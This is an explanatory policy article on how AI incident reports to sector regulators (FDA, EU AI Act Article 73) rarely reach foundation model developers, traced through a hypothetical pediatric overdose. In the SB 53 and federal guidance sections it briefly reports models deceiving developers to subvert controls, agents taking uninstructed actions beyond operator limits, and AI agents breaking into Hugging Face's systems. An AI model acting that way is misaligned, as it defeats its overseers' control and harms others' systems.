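# Passing sector regulators' AI incident reports back to the developers of the underlying models

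## How a model's failure reaches a regulator, and where the report stops

Incident reporting means notifying a public authority when a product or service has harmed someone, or has failed in a way that could have. Each field has its own system. Hospitals and device makers report to a medical device regulator, banks to a financial supervisor, and carmakers to a road safety agency. These sector regulators use the reports to find faults, warn users and press for recalls.

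AI complicates the arrangement because one model can now be built into products in many fields. A foundation model, which EU law calls a general-purpose AI model, is a large AI model that one company trains for general use and other companies build into their products. The same model may draft prescriptions in a hospital, answer complaints at a bank and talk to a child through a toy. A fault in it can appear in all of these places, and the reports will then go to separate regulators that have no routine reason to compare them. The company that trained the model may never hear of the problem, and neither may the public bodies that oversee the most capable models. The practical question is which of these reports ought to reach the company and those bodies, and by what route.

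### One wrong dose

In a hypothetical case, a company that trains a foundation model (the model developer) sells access to it over the internet. A second company (the product maker) uses that access to build a clinical assistant that reads a patient's notes and drafts medication orders. A hospital in the United States (the deployer) buys the assistant, and a doctor there asks it for a child's antibiotic dose. The reference text gives a daily amount per kilogram, which the pharmacy should split into three doses, but the model uses the daily amount as the amount for each dose. The draft looks ordinary, and the doctor signs it. Over two days the child receives three times the intended quantity and suffers kidney damage.

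Suppose that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the assistant as a medical device, which it does not do for all clinical software. The hospital then has a legal duty to send the device's manufacturer a written report of a serious injury within 10 work days, and to report to the FDA only if it does not know who the manufacturer is, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. If the child had died, the hospital would have had to report to both. It would not have needed proof that the device contributed to the death. Information that "reasonably suggests" the device may have done so is enough, according to the text of the rule that FindLaw reproduces. If a nurse had caught the error before giving the drug, the hospital would not have had to report it, because reporting a malfunction alone is voluntary for hospitals.

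The manufacturer in this chain is the product maker, which must itself report the matter to the FDA within 30 days of becoming aware of it, according to a guide to the rules from Greenlight Guru, a software supplier to device companies. The chain of reports ends there. The FDA now knows that a clinical assistant drafted a threefold overdose, and the product maker knows which model the assistant was using. The model developer's engineers could find out why the model misread a daily figure, but the developer won't know about the failure unless the product maker gets in touch.

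The company may well report the fault to the model's developer, as any customer might with a faulty part. But it could instead add a dose calculator, rewrite the instructions it sends to the model, or switch to a rival developer. Any of these might repair the assistant, but the fault would remain for every other company that builds on the same model.

### Reports that model developers file

The hospital's report is a sector report, which describes a product and a harm. Several newer laws require a different kind of report, which model developers file about their own models with a frontier AI authority, meaning a public body responsible for the most capable models. The main examples are Article 55 of the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws differ on whether the child's injury would count.

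Europe has the lowest threshold for harm. Article 55 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it began a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Article 73 places a separate reporting duty on makers of high-risk products, with exemptions for some products that sector laws already cover. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only Article 73.

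A voluntary Code of Practice sets out what an Article 55 report should look like, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. Under the Code, in the English text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a single death is reportable within 10 days and serious harm to one person's health within 15, even if the model led to it only indirectly. The overdose could therefore qualify if the hospital were in Europe. But the deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so if nobody tells the developer, no report is due.

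Signatories to the Code undertake to look through police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell product makers and users about any direct channels for reporting to the developer or the AI Office. Product makers should therefore know where to report, but the Code binds only the developers who sign it, so it cannot oblige product makers to do so. A developer could also search a device regulator's public database, but it would recognise its own model only if an entry named it.

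Delay also makes it more likely that evidence will be lost. The developer's final report must contain a root cause analysis, including the inputs to the model and the outputs that led to the harm, and in the hypothetical case the hospital and the product maker hold much of that evidence. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, describes the Commission's worry that such information is scattered and that companies easily lose or overwrite it before the developer learns of the incident.

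California's law starts somewhere else. SB 53 covers developers of foundation models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and gives them 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four events that meet the definition:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
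- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The overdose fits none of them. Nobody touched the weights, and the model made an error but did not deceive its developer. "Loss of control" seems closer, since there was a bodily injury and the statute does not define the phrase, but the model was doing the job the doctor had given it, and the doctor signed the result. SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack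 or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A dosing error is none of these, so it would not qualify even if the same misreading injured 60 children in 60 hospitals and all the injuries counted as one incident.

Legislators intended SB 53 to be narrow. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as much narrower than the bill the governor vetoed the year before. The law can exclude even events much closer to its purpose than a medication error. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell short of the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

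New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will not change the result for the child. Its definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), follows California's almost word for word. The main difference for reporting is the developer's deadline, which the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets at 72 hours.

Federal guidance is similar. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the practices' central category is an agent that takes significant uninstructed actions and so compromises the limits its operator has set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.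 The overdose, by contrast, injured someone without any limit being crossed.

Under the two state laws, reports can move between authorities only outward from the state offices that receive them. California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may send developers' reports to other state agencies and the federal government, and New York's new office has a similar power. Both laws give developers and members of the public a way to submit reports, but neither requires a device regulator to submit any.

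### The case for telling the developer, and the case against

Only the developer can change the model that everyone else in the chain uses. When the model runs on the developer's servers, a product maker controls little beyond the inputs and how it uses the outputs. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets a product maker retrain its own copy, but this fixes only that copy.

The other reason is that the fault may recur. A model that confuses daily amounts with single doses could make the same mistake in a pharmacy's app or a home-care service, and each product maker would see only its own case. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the signs of an incident are scattered among developers, cloud providers and the companies that build on models, and none of them sees everything.

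The developer's own monitoring seems unlikely to catch the problem. Automated filters mostly screen for content that breaks the developer's policies, and a wrong dose in a well-formed order looks like a good answer. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers service faults and can't be applied directly to patient injuries, but it suggests that automated monitoring leaves large gaps even where engineers have good tools.

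A simple opposing view is that the product maker should answer for the finished product. It chose the model and judged it fit to dose children. It also wrote the instructions, picked the reference text and designed the screen on which the doctor clicked "sign", and the real cause of the overdose may lie in any of these. The model's developer cannot test for every use that a customer may think of. EU law tends to support this view. Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the definition of an AI system's "provider" as whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A product maker that could pass responsibility for its failures to the model's developer might also test less carefully.

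This is a strong argument about responsibility, but it does not settle who should be informed. A company can be responsible for its product and still tell the developer about a flaw in the underlying model.

The objection about volume is harder to answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that overly broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Broad reporting duties would burden its members, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the argument does not depend on that. A developer with thousands of business customers would receive many reports of incidents that its model did not cause. The brief also warns of the opposite failure, in which information never reaches those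 who need it because nobody has the job of receiving it, as happened with the overdose report.

Product makers may have their own reasons to keep quiet. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which describes what failed and who knew, is as useful to a plaintiff as to an engineer. A company facing a lawsuit over an injured child will hesitate to send one to a supplier.

### Four questions for any reporting system

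Whether a report can help upstream (to the model developer and the frontier AI authority) depends on four practical questions, whose answers vary by field.

1. Does the report record the model? The assistant's name and version number identify the product, but the model behind it can change while both stay the same. What a later reader needs is a model identifier, a code or name that fixes which model, and which version of it, the product was using at the time. Existing forms differ on this. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template for product incidents concentrates on the product's database number, serial or batch number and software version, while researchers at Georgetown University have proposed asking for documentation of the model as well.

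2. Does anyone tell the model developer or the frontier AI authority? A legal duty to do so is the clearest case, but a contract between product maker and developer could serve, and so could a regulator that forwards what it receives.

3. Does anyone pool reports across products? Pooling means counting reports about different products together because the products share a component. A single overdose may be an accident of one hospital's software. The same misreading in several unrelated products would be a signal, a pattern that suggests a new or growing problem and calls for investigation. Nobody has yet settled how to do the counting: Sidhu and colleagues list among their open problems how to treat harm from one model that is spread over many separate deployments.

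4. Can the recipient act? A device regulator has power over the assistant but usually not over a general-purpose model that its maker bought in. The developer can retrain the model or warn its other customers, but without the inputs and outputs from the hospital it may be unable to reproduce the error. The AI Office can now demand information from a developer, and even order a model's recall, provided that it learns there is something to ask about.

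## The EU AI Act: which failures are reported, and to whom

Under the EU AI Act, product makers report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73), and developers of the most capable models report to the AI Office (Article 55). National authorities must also notify the European Commission, which houses the AI Office. Even so, news of a product's failure will often not reach the officials who oversee the model inside it, because exemptions cover many of the products where a failure does the most harm and a 2026 amendment has postponed much of the remaining reporting. Nobody has a duty to tell the model's developer.

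### From the incident to the Commission

Article 73 covers only "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are a regulated product, such as a medical device, lift or toy, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Others are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, recruitment, biometric identification or running critical infrastructure. An ordinary chatbot or writing tool normally fits neither description, so Article 73 does not require its maker to report any harm it causes.

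A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Act's *Article 73* sets out the steps below, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* adds details about deployers.

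1. The deployer tells the product maker within 24 hours, and then the authorities. If the maker does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the maker's duties.
2. The maker reports to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. It must do so as soon as it finds that its system caused the harm or probably did. The outer limit is 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". An incomplete first report is acceptable.
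3. The maker investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until it has told the authority.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it also informs the public bodies that protect them.
5. The authority immediately notifies the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted.

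Under the amended text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the market surveillance authority for regulated products such as toys is normally the one that already oversees them, and for banks it is the financial supervisor. An Article 73 report therefore usually goes first to a sector regulator, which will know more about toys or loans than about foundation models.

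The ban on altering the system could help anyone who later wants to examine the model. The European Commission counts software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as relevant alterations, so a product maker that wanted to switch models the day after an accident would probably have to tell the authority first. But the ban applies only to the product maker, so a developer that runs the model on its own servers may update or retire that version without knowing that anyone needs it.

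A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several countries. The term mostly doesn't cover one model that fails in many products. One version of the test requires that the same operator commit the breach in at least three countries at once. A single maker's product could meet that test, but three makers whose products fail because of a shared model could not, because they are separate operators.

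The duty to notify the Commission is the only part of this procedure that automatically sends reports upstream, and the Commission is the right institution to receive them. But Article 73 does not require the notice to name the underlying model. Without the name, the AI Office would struggle to connect a report about a toy with a report about a recruitment tool built on the same model.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

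Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI currently makes it hard to see who must file a report under it. The Omnibus, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the wording or starting date of Article 73. It postpones the part of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk and what their makers must do, until 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The natural reading seems to be that, until those dates, there is a duty to report incidents with high-risk systems, but the rule that makes a system high-risk does not yet apply. The Omnibus does not state the consequence for Article 73.

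Older products may stay outside the reporting system permanently. Under the amended transition rule, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, if one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If replacing a product's foundation model counts as a significant design change, many products will lose their exemption within a year or two, because developers replace models often. Otherwise, a clinical assistant first sold in early 2028 could run on a succession of models without its maker ever having to file a report under Article 73.

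### What the exemptions remove

Three provisions narrow Article 73 where other EU law already regulates the product or its maker. Paragraph 10 limits what medical device makers must report under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental-rights law, so they report deaths and injuries only under the device rules.

Paragraph 9 has the same effect for makers of Annex III systems who already have an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. In its draft guidance, the European Commission names the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity for infrastructure and, for finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), under which banks report major failures of their computer systems. The two-day limit for infrastructure, the shortest deadline in Article 73, therefore applies in few cases. If an AI system permanently disables part of a power grid, for example,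 a maker that already reports such events under NIS2 need not meet that deadline.

Article 2(2) goes further and removes Article 73 entirely, including the duty to report fundamental rights infringements, for AI in the products listed in Section B of Annex I, which include motor vehicles, aircraft and marine equipment. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group. However, the Commission must add requirements that reflect Article 73 to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, so makers of industrial robots should then have a similar reporting duty.

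It is unsettled how much paragraphs 9 and 10 reduce what the Commission is told. They limit what has to be notified but don't change the definition of a serious incident, and paragraph 11 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of "any serious incident". Read literally, this would include a fatal misdiagnosis that an authority learned of through the device rules. Paragraph 10 supports that reading because it names a national authority as the recipient, and so seems to cover only makers' reports. But one can argue that the exemptions exist to prevent duplicate reporting, and that requiring authorities to forward the same events would bring it back. The draft guidance repeats paragraph 11 without choosing a reading. The question doesn't arise for cars, because Article 2(2) removes paragraph 11 along with the other reporting rules.

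### Four failures

Suppose that the postponed dates have passed and that four products, all sold after those dates, use the same foundation model.

If imaging software misses a brain bleed and the doctor sends home a patient who then dies of it, the software's maker reports the death under the medical device rules, because the software is a medical device. The maker would also have to report under Article 73 only if the software infringed fundamental rights, for example by missing bleeds far more often in women. The European Commission would count only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". The draft guidance's first example of indirect harm is a wrong analysis of a medical image that misleads a physician, even though Article 73(10) normally excludes this kind of event.

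If a loan-scoring system that a bank built for itself misreads income figures and rejects thousands of sound applications over a week, the bank may have to report a major computer incident under DORA. It has to report under the AI Act only if the errors discriminate, as in the Commission's example of a model that uses postcodes and so refuses loans to people from mostly minority neighbourhoods. Both reports would go to a financial supervisor. If the bank had bought the system from a software company, the AI Act duty could differ, because paragraph 9 exempts makers who have an equivalent duty of their own, and a software company may have none. (The draft guidance is confusing on this point because it discusses whether the AI systems themselves are "financial entities".) The practical difference would be small, because a wrongly refused loan is not a death, a power cut or damage to property,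 and so without discrimination it is probably not a serious incident.

The third product is a car that crashes and kills a passenger after its driving software mistakes a closed lane for an open one. Article 73 does not require the carmaker to report the crash. Any duty to report it would come from vehicle law.

If a talking toy told a child how to strike a match and the child suffered serious burns, the toy maker would have 15 days under Article 73 to inform the toy authority, which would then notify the Commission. Article 73 applies in full to toys because they are in Section A of Annex I. The maker may also have to report the event under toy safety law. All of this depends on whether the toy is high-risk, which its maker might well dispute. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or user assistance, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. The maker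 could say that conversation is just such a feature. A regulator could reply that the next paragraph still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The maker could also argue that the toy is not high-risk because toy law does not require an outside assessment of it.

If the same flaw in the model caused all four events, four authorities would each hold part of the evidence. The Commission could count on hearing about the toy, provided the regulator won that argument. It could count on hearing about the other events only if they involved discrimination or if the literal reading of paragraph 11 prevailed, and discrimination would not be enough in the case of the car.

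### What the draft guidance leaves open

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, and companies could comment until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. It does not seem to have published a final version. The draft is also out of date in places, since it still lists machinery among the products Article 73 covers.

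The European Commission's first stated purpose for the reporting duty is to create an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. A faulty foundation model would produce such a pattern across several makers' products, but the draft contains no method for finding one. The section on the Commission's own role is a single line of notes: "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System". This seems to mean that the Commission would warn authorities in other countries, but it is unclear whether it would also warn the AI Office's model specialists or the model's developer.

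The Commission's guidance includes two short paragraphs for model developers. In them, the Commission repeats the wording of Article 55, refers developers to the Code of Practice and promises a reporting template, which it has since published. It instructs product makers on cooperating with authorities, but not on contacting the company whose model they used.

Other gaps are typical of a draft. The example for medical devices is an ellipsis in brackets, and a sentence on when to contact the bodies that certify products breaks off after the word "if". More importantly, the Commission puts off explaining how reporting under Article 73 fits with reporting under sector laws and under general laws such as the Cyber Resilience Act, which has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. That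 explanation would presumably include any rule on sharing reports between these systems.

### The developer's own duty

The developer's duty to report to the AI Office is tied to the model rather than the product. Article 55(1)(c), as reproduced by act legal, also requires the developer to report possible corrective measures and, "as appropriate", to report to national authorities.

None of the exemptions in Article 73 applies to this duty. Article 2(2) also restricts only the rules for AI systems and does not mention models. If the developer learned that its model had contributed to the fatal crash, it would have to tell the AI Office, although the carmaker would not have to. The same goes for the missed bleed. On paper, Article 55 therefore covers failures that Article 73 leaves out, at least for models large enough to count as a systemic risk.

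Its outer boundary is less clear, because the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, October 2026) argued that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents might not be. That problem mainly affects accidents inside a developer's own laboratory. Each of the four products plainly involves an AI system, and at least two of the cases involved a death, but the developer can't report incidents it doesn't know about.

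Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice is meant to help with this. Under it, developers promise to search outside sources and publicise direct reporting channels. In effect, they agree to find the reports themselves, and no regulator has to send any. This could work fairly well for the car and the toy, because fatal crashes make the news and an angry parent may post a recording of the toy and name the company whose model it uses. The bank's lost week might also reach the newspapers, though probably as a "technical fault". The missed bleed will most likely appear only in a device report.

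Developers also cannot expect to read the Article 73 reports themselves. Authorities must protect business secrets in the information they obtain under the Act, so a signatory that searches public sources may never see such a report. The confidentiality article still lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings, so secrecy alone would not stop an authority from alerting a developer, but nothing requires it to do so.

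The direct channel depends on the product maker, whose lawyers may advise it not to report. The developer also has mixed incentives. It wants to fix faults before they spread, but each message through the channel may also start the deadline for its own report. The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. That may make a developer more willing to report what it knows, but it won't give the developer any new information. Commitment 9 will probably bring in failures that are already public and linked to a named model, but most sector reports are neither public nor linked to one.

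### Links between the two tracks

A few provisions connect product makers and national authorities with model developers and the AI Office. The most practical is Article 25(4), which requires the maker of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus rewrote this paragraph to mention AI models expressly and made breaches of it punishable by fines. Developers who publish their models' weights are not exempt, although the paragraph exempts other free and open-source components.

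The agreement exists to give the product maker information from the developer. For example, the maker must investigate serious incidents and may need the developer's help to do so. To get that help, it would have to tell the developer what went wrong. A careful developer could also write a requirement to notify it of incidents into the contract, though Article 25(4) does not demand one. The duty to make these agreements is among the postponed provisions and may also be narrowed. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where sector laws already protect people equally well, and for the products concerned it may limit a range of duties that includes Article 25 but not Article 73.

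The Omnibus also expanded Article 25(2), which applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original maker must now tell that company about the system's known limitations and failure modes. This would be a good way to pass on lessons from earlier incidents, but the duty doesn't apply if the original maker has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

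Article 75(3), which the Omnibus left unchanged, gives authorities their own route to the AI Office. Suppose the toy authority cannot finish its investigation because the developer will not release information about the model. Once the authority has made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. From the request, the AI Office would learn that a particular model is suspected in a particular accident, a connection that the ordinary notice to the Commission may lack. But the request comes late, and only if the authority already suspects the model, so an authority that blames the toy's design will have no reason to send one. Under Article 88(2), authorities may also ask the Commission to use its powers over model developers where the authorities' own work requires it.

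Product makers can go to the AI Office directly under Article 89(2), which gives "downstream providers" (companies that build on someone else's model) a right to complain about the model's developer. The complaint must identify the rule that the developer has broken. This makes it poorly suited to most accidents, because a developer may have broken no rule when its model misreads a scan or an income figure. A company that depends on the developer for its main component will also hesitate to accuse it.

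One type of notice might name the model. When a product maker fails to correct a dangerous system and the authority restricts or withdraws it, Article 79 requires the authority to inform the Commission and the other member states, with details of the system's origin and supply chain. Article 82 requires similar details for systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. A foundation model is surely part of the supply chain. But these notices follow a formal finding by the authority, so they will be far rarer than incident reports. The AI Act's procedures also do not apply to regulated products already covered by equivalent procedures in sector law.

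The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert allows the office to start evaluating the model. A cluster of similar failures in unrelated products would be good grounds for an alert, but the article on alerts does not give the panel access to incident reports. The AI Office does pursue incidents it knows about. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

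The Omnibus added one direct route for reporting a product's failure to the AI Office. Where the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the high-risk system built on it, the system's maker now reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information on to a national authority. Regulated products, critical infrastructure and the systems of financial institutions are excluded, so none of the four failures would qualify. The route is also least needed in these cases, because a developer that makes the product itself will normally hear of the failure from its own customers. It could be more useful for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, where the new rule applies whoever developed the model. A platform that uses another company's model in a high-risk system would have to report that system's failures to the AI Office,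 but the rule does not require the platform or the office to tell the other company.

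## Medical devices: reports that name the device but not the model

The EU AI Act leaves the reporting of deaths and injuries from AI medical devices mostly to the device rules, so any official information about them has to come from device reports. In the United States, those reports identify the failed product in detail but have no field for the foundation model inside it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has suggested that model developers could give it confidential files about their models for use in reviewing new products. With some changes, these files could also show which injuries involve the same model.

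### What goes into a report

Part 803 of the FDA's regulations gives the product maker 30 days to report the overdose. The deadline shortens to five work days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. The maker must also report some near misses. Even if a nurse had caught the wrong dose, the maker would have had to report the malfunction if it heard about it and a repeat was likely to cause death or serious injury. Doctors and patients can report to the FDA voluntarily.

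The model developer has no part in this reporting. Under Part 803, a component supplier has to report only if the component is itself a device that is ready for use. The FDA has acknowledged that foundation models may not be medical devices themselves, and a model sold for general use normally isn't one.

The product maker must investigate each event and evaluate its cause. A thorough investigation would trace the overdose to the model, but the maker could stop as soon as it had a workaround.

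The mandatory form, FDA 3500A, has fields for the product's brand name, manufacturer, catalogue number, serial number and lot number. It also has a field for the "model number", but this is the manufacturer's number for the device and doesn't identify an AI model. The reporter describes the event in free text, and the maker picks standard codes for the kind of problem and the component involved. These codes cover software, and one covers errors in calculating a dose, so the maker could classify the overdose quite accurately. But no code distinguishes one developer's model from another's. The maker could name the model in the free text, but anyone who wanted to count such cases would then have to search thousands of narratives, and could miss some if makers used different names for the same model.

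The form also has a field for the unique device identifier, a code that the maker puts on the product's label or, for software, on its start-up screen or in a menu. One part of the code identifies the product and its maker. The other part identifies the unit or batch, and for downloaded software it includes the version number. The code therefore identifies which release of the clinical assistant the doctor used, but reports from before and after a change of the underlying model could have the same code.

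The FDA removes confidential details from device reports and publishes them in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Anyone can search it by product or manufacturer, but a model developer needs to know which products to look for. The FDA warns that the reports alone are not enough to calculate how often a device fails, because many failures go unreported and the database does not record how often people use each device.

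Some medical uses of foundation models will never produce a device report. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists care coordination, clinical documentation and patient outreach as uses that may fall outside the FDA's authority over devices. If a note-taking tool wrote the wrong dose into a patient's record and a doctor relied on it, the hospital might have no duty to file a device report, even if the tool used the same model as the clinical assistant.

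### What researchers have found in the reports

Lyell, Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2023), in *More than Algorithms*, examined 266 MAUDE reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. They classified each problem as one with the device or with the way someone used it. The device was at fault in 93% of cases, but the main contributor in 82% of all events was the data going into the device. About 16% of the reports described actual harm. Mistakes in use were rare, but they were about four times as likely to harm someone as device problems.

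If a regulator forwarded every report about a device that contains AI, developers might receive mostly irrelevant ones, about problems such as a bad scan or a faulty sensor. Somebody would have to sort the reports first, and they often lack the information needed for that. Handley, Krevat, Fong and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They found that 108 (25%) were potentially related to the AI, and another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

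The reports are also concentrated in very few products. Babic, Cohen, Stern and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found fewer than a thousand reports for more than 800 AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 to 2023. Over 90% concerned two products, a laboratory system that identifies bacteria and a blood glucose monitor. Some of the devices with few or no reports may be very safe and others little used, but users probably also often fail to notice errors. A patient can see that a glucose reading makes no sense, whereas a radiologist who trusts a scan-reading program may never find out that it missed a tumour. Babic and colleagues also argue that the reporting categories suit devices that break, and fit poorly when an algorithm slowly loses accuracy because its patients have changed.

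All three studies deal with an older kind of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices but does not appear to have authorised any that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. A possible exception is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, says UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the medical decisions.

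The older devices also make a weakness in the form hard to notice. Many of their makers trained their own algorithms for a single task, so a report that named the device came close to identifying the algorithm too. When a maker buys a model that its competitors also use, the product's name no longer identifies the model.

### Why the FDA would test the finished product

In August 2026, the FDA set out its early thinking on generative AI in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper contains questions and possible approaches but no policy, and the agency takes no position on whether it has the legal power to adopt these approaches. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal guidance could be months or years away, noting that the FDA followed a 2019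 discussion paper on AI devices with an action plan in 2021 and key guidance only years later.

The approach under discussion resembles how doctors are assessed. A product would first go through standardised tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running the product in a hospital without showing its output to the staff treating patients. The amount of testing would depend on how independently the product acts and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone.

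In both stages the FDA would evaluate the product that patients or doctors use, "not the foundation model standing alone", as Innolitics quotes the paper. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that a model's own test results would probably not be enough, because the maker's instructions to the model, the documents the product retrieves, its safety filters and its screen design can all change how well the product performs. The clinical assistant depends on all of these. A model that handles doses well in a developer's test could still fail when the assistant gives it an ambiguous reference text, and a good assistant could catch a poor model's error.

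One of the ten proposed test areas closely matches the overdose case. It covers dosing by weight and kidney function, unit conversions, and the handling of implausible values. If the maker had tested the assistant on children's antibiotics, it might have found the misreading before any hospital bought the product.

Testing the finished product makes sense when the FDA is deciding whether a company may sell it, but it is less useful for finding faults that several products share. If three makers each added a safeguard against tripled doses, the FDA might receive three good solutions without knowing that they all address the same fault.

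The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring after a product goes on sale, so this monitoring may become more important. Makers might repeat the tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, or watch for declining performance. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* adds that monitoring may need to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the maker's own. Such checks could catch many wrong drafts that a doctor corrects and nobody reports. But Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, and reports that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to trade evidence before approval for data collected later.

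### When the developer changes the model

In Question 24 of the discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers should detect changes caused by updates to the underlying model and work out whether they affect safety. Older device rules rarely had to address this situation. A developer may update its model for thousands of business customers, and the clinical assistant may behave differently the next morning although its maker has changed nothing.

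Covington describes contracts and technical controls as two ways for a device maker to handle changes to the underlying model. A contract could oblige the developer to announce updates in advance or to keep an old version available for a fixed period. The maker could also run the same test cases every night and compare the answers. Innolitics asked the FDA in October 2024 whether nightly tests would be enough to detect that a cloud provider had changed a model without notice. Such tests would quickly detect a large drop in accuracy. They would detect a rare error, such as misreading one style of dosing table, only if the test cases included that style of table, and perhaps only after many runs, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

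After a change, the maker could repeat the product's pre-approval tests and compare the scores. Whether the FDA would have to approve the change has not been settled. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The predetermined change control plan is an intermediate option, in which a maker describes future changes in advance and the FDA approves them together with the product. Hall Render doubts that makers can specify changes to generative AI fully enough for this to work well, and describing an update that another company has not yet designed will be especially difficult.

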